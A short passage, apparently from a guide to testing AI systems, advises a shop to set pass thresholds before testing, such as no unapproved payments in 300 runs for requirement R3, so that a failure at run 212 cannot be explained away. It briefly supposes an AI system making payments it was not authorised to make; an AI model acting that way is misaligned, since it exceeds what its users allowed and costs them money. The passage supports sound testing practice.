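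The shop isn't subject to Article 9, but it can adopt the most useful part by writing down its thresholds before it runs the tests. For R3, the threshold could be no unapproved payments in 300 runs. A developer who sees one in run 212 then cannot decide that 299 out of 300 is good enough.
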